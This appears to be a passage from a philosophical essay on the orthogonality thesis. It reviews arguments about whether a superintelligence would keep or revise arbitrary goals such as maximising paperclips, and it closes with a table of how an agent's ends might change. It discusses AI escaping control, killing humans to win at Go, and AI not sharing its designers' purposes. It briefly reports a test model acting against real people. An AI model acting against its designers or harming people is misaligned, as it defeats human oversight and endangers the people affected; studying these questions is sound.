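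That is a good reason to doubt that engineers could control an AI just by choosing the right words, but a weaker reason to expect the AI to abandon a strange end, because the AI might decide that useless paperclips still count as paperclips. Dennis agrees that it is hard to imagine something both superintelligent and rigid enough never to rethink what a paperclip is, but she does not think this proves that no such thing could exist.

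Totschnig's bolder argument denies that a general AI could pursue just any goal. Such an AI would understand that a goal gets its authority from a value it serves, so it would regard a goal that serves no value as irrelevant. This seems to treat final ends as means. A paperclip maximiser could agree that goals must serve values and answer that it values paperclips. If that value must serve another, so must the next one, and human ends would fail the test as well.

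Totschnig could stop the regress by appealing to objective values or to values that reason supplies. But he thinks an AI should change its original goal whichever main theory of the source of values is correct, including the theory that values come from the agent's own will. On that theory, it is hard to see what would stop an AI from willing that there be more paperclips.

Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence. He argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Because software can copy itself, an AI would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that shared its goals. It would also see its human designers as earlier members of the same chain, so it would fill in the details of its goal in a way they would recognise. If the goal were to make paperclips, for example, it would make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are not sharply separate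 from other people's either, the AI would look for a policy that took everyone's goals into account.

The argument is weakest when applied to the AI's designers. The AI has reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry on its work. Its designers' purposes explain where its end came from, but that does not oblige it to share them. A daughter whose parents raised her to run the family shop can understand their hopes and still become a nurse. Petersen can reply that an AI still working out what its end is should treat its designers' intentions as evidence. That is true of the AI that read the memo, because its test referred to what its designers wanted.

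Petersen estimates a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He allows that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making objects of a given alloy, shape and size. He therefore questions how likely arbitrary ends are, but leaves open whether they are possible.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. They doubt it for general intelligence, the broad, human-like ability people usually have in mind when they worry about AI escaping control. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a superintelligent agent from reflecting on its goal and revising it, as a person brought up to count grains of sand could. They consider that the agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or might be able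 to but never do so. It might also reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. They object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its ends and would act on whatever ends it had. He thinks it would rarely revise them, for the same reason that his paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI whose only goal is to win at Go should be able to work out that killing all humans would help it win, but not that killing them has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that it can consider both ideas. If utility means winning at Go, and the number of wins stays the same, the second idea is false, and an intelligent agent avoids false beliefs. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the AI can accept that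 killing everyone would reduce utility and still not care.

He concedes that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and must then act on. Without that assumption, human reflection shows only that a general intelligence can revise an arbitrary end, while Müller and Cannon would need to show that it must. Their objection gives some reason to think a sand-counting superintelligence is unlikely, but Bostrom's thesis would hold if such an agent could reflect on its goal and keep counting.

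*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers an objection based on the limits of computation. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, far too many for any machine to examine. The real world contains many more possibilities, so an intelligent agent needs values to direct its attention. In animals, these values evolved together with knowledge. Bitterness, for example, is both unpleasant and a sign of possible poison. Language models learn human values along with facts from human writing. According to the paper, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore have no chance of suggesting human flesh as a raw material. The paper also argues that an AI that ignored all such values to maximise one quantity would face too many possibilities to examine.

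The paper is right that no agent can check everything, but an agent can select what to examine without having humane values. The cached values that a chess program relies on all serve the single end of winning, and a paperclip maximiser could similarly learn to notice wire and ignore poetry. Chess is much simpler than the world, so such a machine might still be hard to build, but the example undercuts the inference from "an intelligence needs values to direct its attention" to "an intelligence cannot have one overriding, arbitrary end". The paper's argument is stronger as a prediction about language models, because they learn from human writing. Even for them, a probability of zero is too confident, given that the model in the UK AI Security Institute's test acted against real people.

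Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an AI's changing end as a path through the space of possible ends. The path could settle almost anywhere if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, but it can settle in only one place if moral truths compel every intelligent agent. There could also be a moderate number of stable ends, and the AI's starting point would determine which one it reached. The orthogonality thesis would then be false of stable ends, but a badly chosen starting point might still lead to a terrible one.

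The table compares the ways in which an integrated agent's ends, or its beliefs about them, could change.

| Route | What a new fact does | What changes | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting ends | Exposes the conflict without settling it | Its plans, and sometimes one of its ends | Any end that does not yield |
| Vague end | Clarifies the end | The detailed version of the end | The general end |
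| New theory of the world | Clarifies the end, or shows that its object does not exist | The concepts that describe the end | Whatever part of the end fits the new theory |
| Self-discovery | Corrects a belief about the end | The agent's belief about what it wants | The end itself |
| Means turned into an end | Cannot remove the desire by showing that the thing is useless | Why the agent wants the thing | The desire for it |
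| Strategic rewriting | Gives a reason to replace the end | The end itself | Whatever the change secures for the old end |
| Accident | Nothing, because the agent does not foresee the change | The end itself | Possibly nothing |
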